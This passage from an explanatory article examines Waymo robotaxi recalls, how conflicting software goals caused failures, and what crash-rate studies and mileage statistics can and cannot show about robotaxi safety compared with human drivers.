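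This car followed the officer's gestures at first. The failure seems to have been in how the software responded when the officer disappeared from view. A human driver would assume that an officer hidden behind a passing van still wants traffic to wait. The failure resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software had good measurements of a woman's movement but discarded them whenever her label changed. That comparison is a guess, because the published account doesn't make clear whether this car's software lost track of the officer, kept track of the officer but gave more weight to a green light, or misread a new signal.

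### Known situations and conflicting aims

Waymo's engineers knew about every type of situation in the five recalls. According to Waymo, in the school bus and flood cases the software also detected what mattered before the car did the wrong thing. The simplest version of the critics' argument, that a car fails because it meets something nobody put in the data or the rules, doesn't describe these cases well.

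A subtler version does better. In several of them, two sensible aims conflicted. Stay stopped for a school bus, but don't hold up a bus. Stay out of closed lanes, but avoid hazards in the open ones. The Cruise car that dragged a woman in 2023 was likewise following a reasonable rule about getting out of traffic. Engineers can foresee each aim and still fail to foresee what happens when two of them meet. With 40 aims there are

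(40 × 39) / 2 = 780

pairs, before anyone considers how a pair behaves in rain or at a different speed. A software update can also change the outcome for a pair that used to work, as the August 2025 release did.

A lack of foresight is therefore still part of the explanation, but much of what the engineers failed to foresee was how their own software would behave. More recordings of school buses would probably not have exposed the fault, but testing the new release on simulated school-bus stops might have, if the simulated car waited long enough for the software to change the plan.

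Recalls are also a poor sample of failures, because a company can recall software over an identifiable problem that happens repeatedly, such as those involving buses, floods and cones. If a car reacted badly to a juggler in an intersection, the incident might never happen again and nobody would file a recall over it. The recalls are therefore good evidence that the cars still fail in familiar situations, but very weak evidence of how often they fail in strange ones.

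### Crash rates compared with human drivers

A robotaxi service can have many recalls and still be safer than the drivers it replaces. Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars had "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians", or about 92% fewer.

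The most detailed peer-reviewed study behind such claims is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, published in 2025 by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and divided them by the miles its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel through January 2025. For the human benchmark, they used police crash records, limited to similar vehicles on the same kinds of road in the same places. They compared the rates for 11 types of crash.

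Waymo's cars had 96% fewer collisions between vehicles at intersections with a reported injury (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%), the largest reduction of the 11 crash types. They also had significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and were not significantly worse in any type.

One objection to the study is that Waymo employees wrote it and the mileage data comes from the company, although the crash reports are public, which limits how far the study could be wrong without somebody noticing. Another is that the human benchmark is adjusted upward. Robotaxi companies have to report even minor crashes, while people often don't tell the police about theirs, so researchers raise the human figure to allow for unreported crashes. If a third of human injury crashes never reach the police, the adjustment would raise the benchmark by half. A 92% reduction would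 then be 88% without the adjustment, so it would account for only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

Other choices in the comparison matter more, and each favors Waymo. The benchmark includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers, so a robotaxi that does better than the benchmark isn't necessarily safer than a careful driver. An empty robotaxi has no occupants to injure. Waymo can also keep its cars parked in bad weather or away from a difficult road, as it did after the flood, whereas many people still have to get to work. These advantages are unlikely to account for a difference of 80% or 90%, however.

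For the argument about unforeseen situations, there is a bigger problem. A crash rate is an average over all driving, and most driving is ordinary. Take some invented figures:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations | 3.90 | 0.39 |
| Unusual situations | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Total | 4.00 | 1.39 |

The robotaxi in this example is ten times worse than people in unusual situations but still has 65% fewer injury crashes overall. The overall rate is more useful to someone choosing a taxi. Judging whether the car can cope with the unforeseen requires the rate in unusual situations, which no company or regulator has published.

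Almost none of the behaviour in the recalls shows up in crash rates. Waymo reports no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the closed lanes in October and November. The study also ends before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, so its results don't apply to the roads where the construction-zone failures happened.

Crash counts can also include a crash without showing whether the car drove badly. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA, the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during the morning drop-off, with other children and a crossing guard nearby, and had minor injuries. This counts as one injury crash whether the car was driving too fast for a street full of children or did better than any person could have. The situation was also foreseeable, since driving manuals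 cover children running out from between parked cars.

### What mileage can show about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even large fleets learn about them slowly. The calculation used earlier for Cruise, in which N miles without an event rule out any rate above 3/N with 95% confidence, is known as the rule of three. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied it to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a fleet is at least that safe, it would have to drive

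3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. Kalra and Paddock worked out that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years.

Waymo's fleet is far bigger than that. It had driven more than 200 million miles by August 2026, and at roughly two million miles a week it would reach 275 million during 2027. That would be enough only if there had been no deaths, since one death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles. Someone also has to decide whether to count a death in which another driver hit a stopped robotaxi. The figure for human drivers covers every kind of road and vehicle, including rural highways and motorcycles, so it is a rough standard for a city taxi.

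The smaller a fleet's safety advantage over human drivers, the more miles it takes to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock estimate that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take about 11 billion miles. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below the human rate, it would have about a 75% chance of recording at most one death in 435 million miles, which would be enough to show with 95% confidence that its cars were safer than people. Waymo may therefore be able to show this within a few years, if its advantage is as large for deaths as it appears to be for injuries.

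That calculation treats all the miles as if the same software had driven them. The version with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about seven weeks and drove about 14 million miles. By the rule of three, having no events over that distance rules out only rates above one event per 4.7 million miles. The earlier miles are relevant if most of the software stayed the same, but in this case the part that had changed caused the fault.

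Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times in October and November without hitting anyone. If those entries were independent, the same rule would exclude only a collision risk above about one in four per entry. The evidence is weaker than that because three of the entries happened on the same day.
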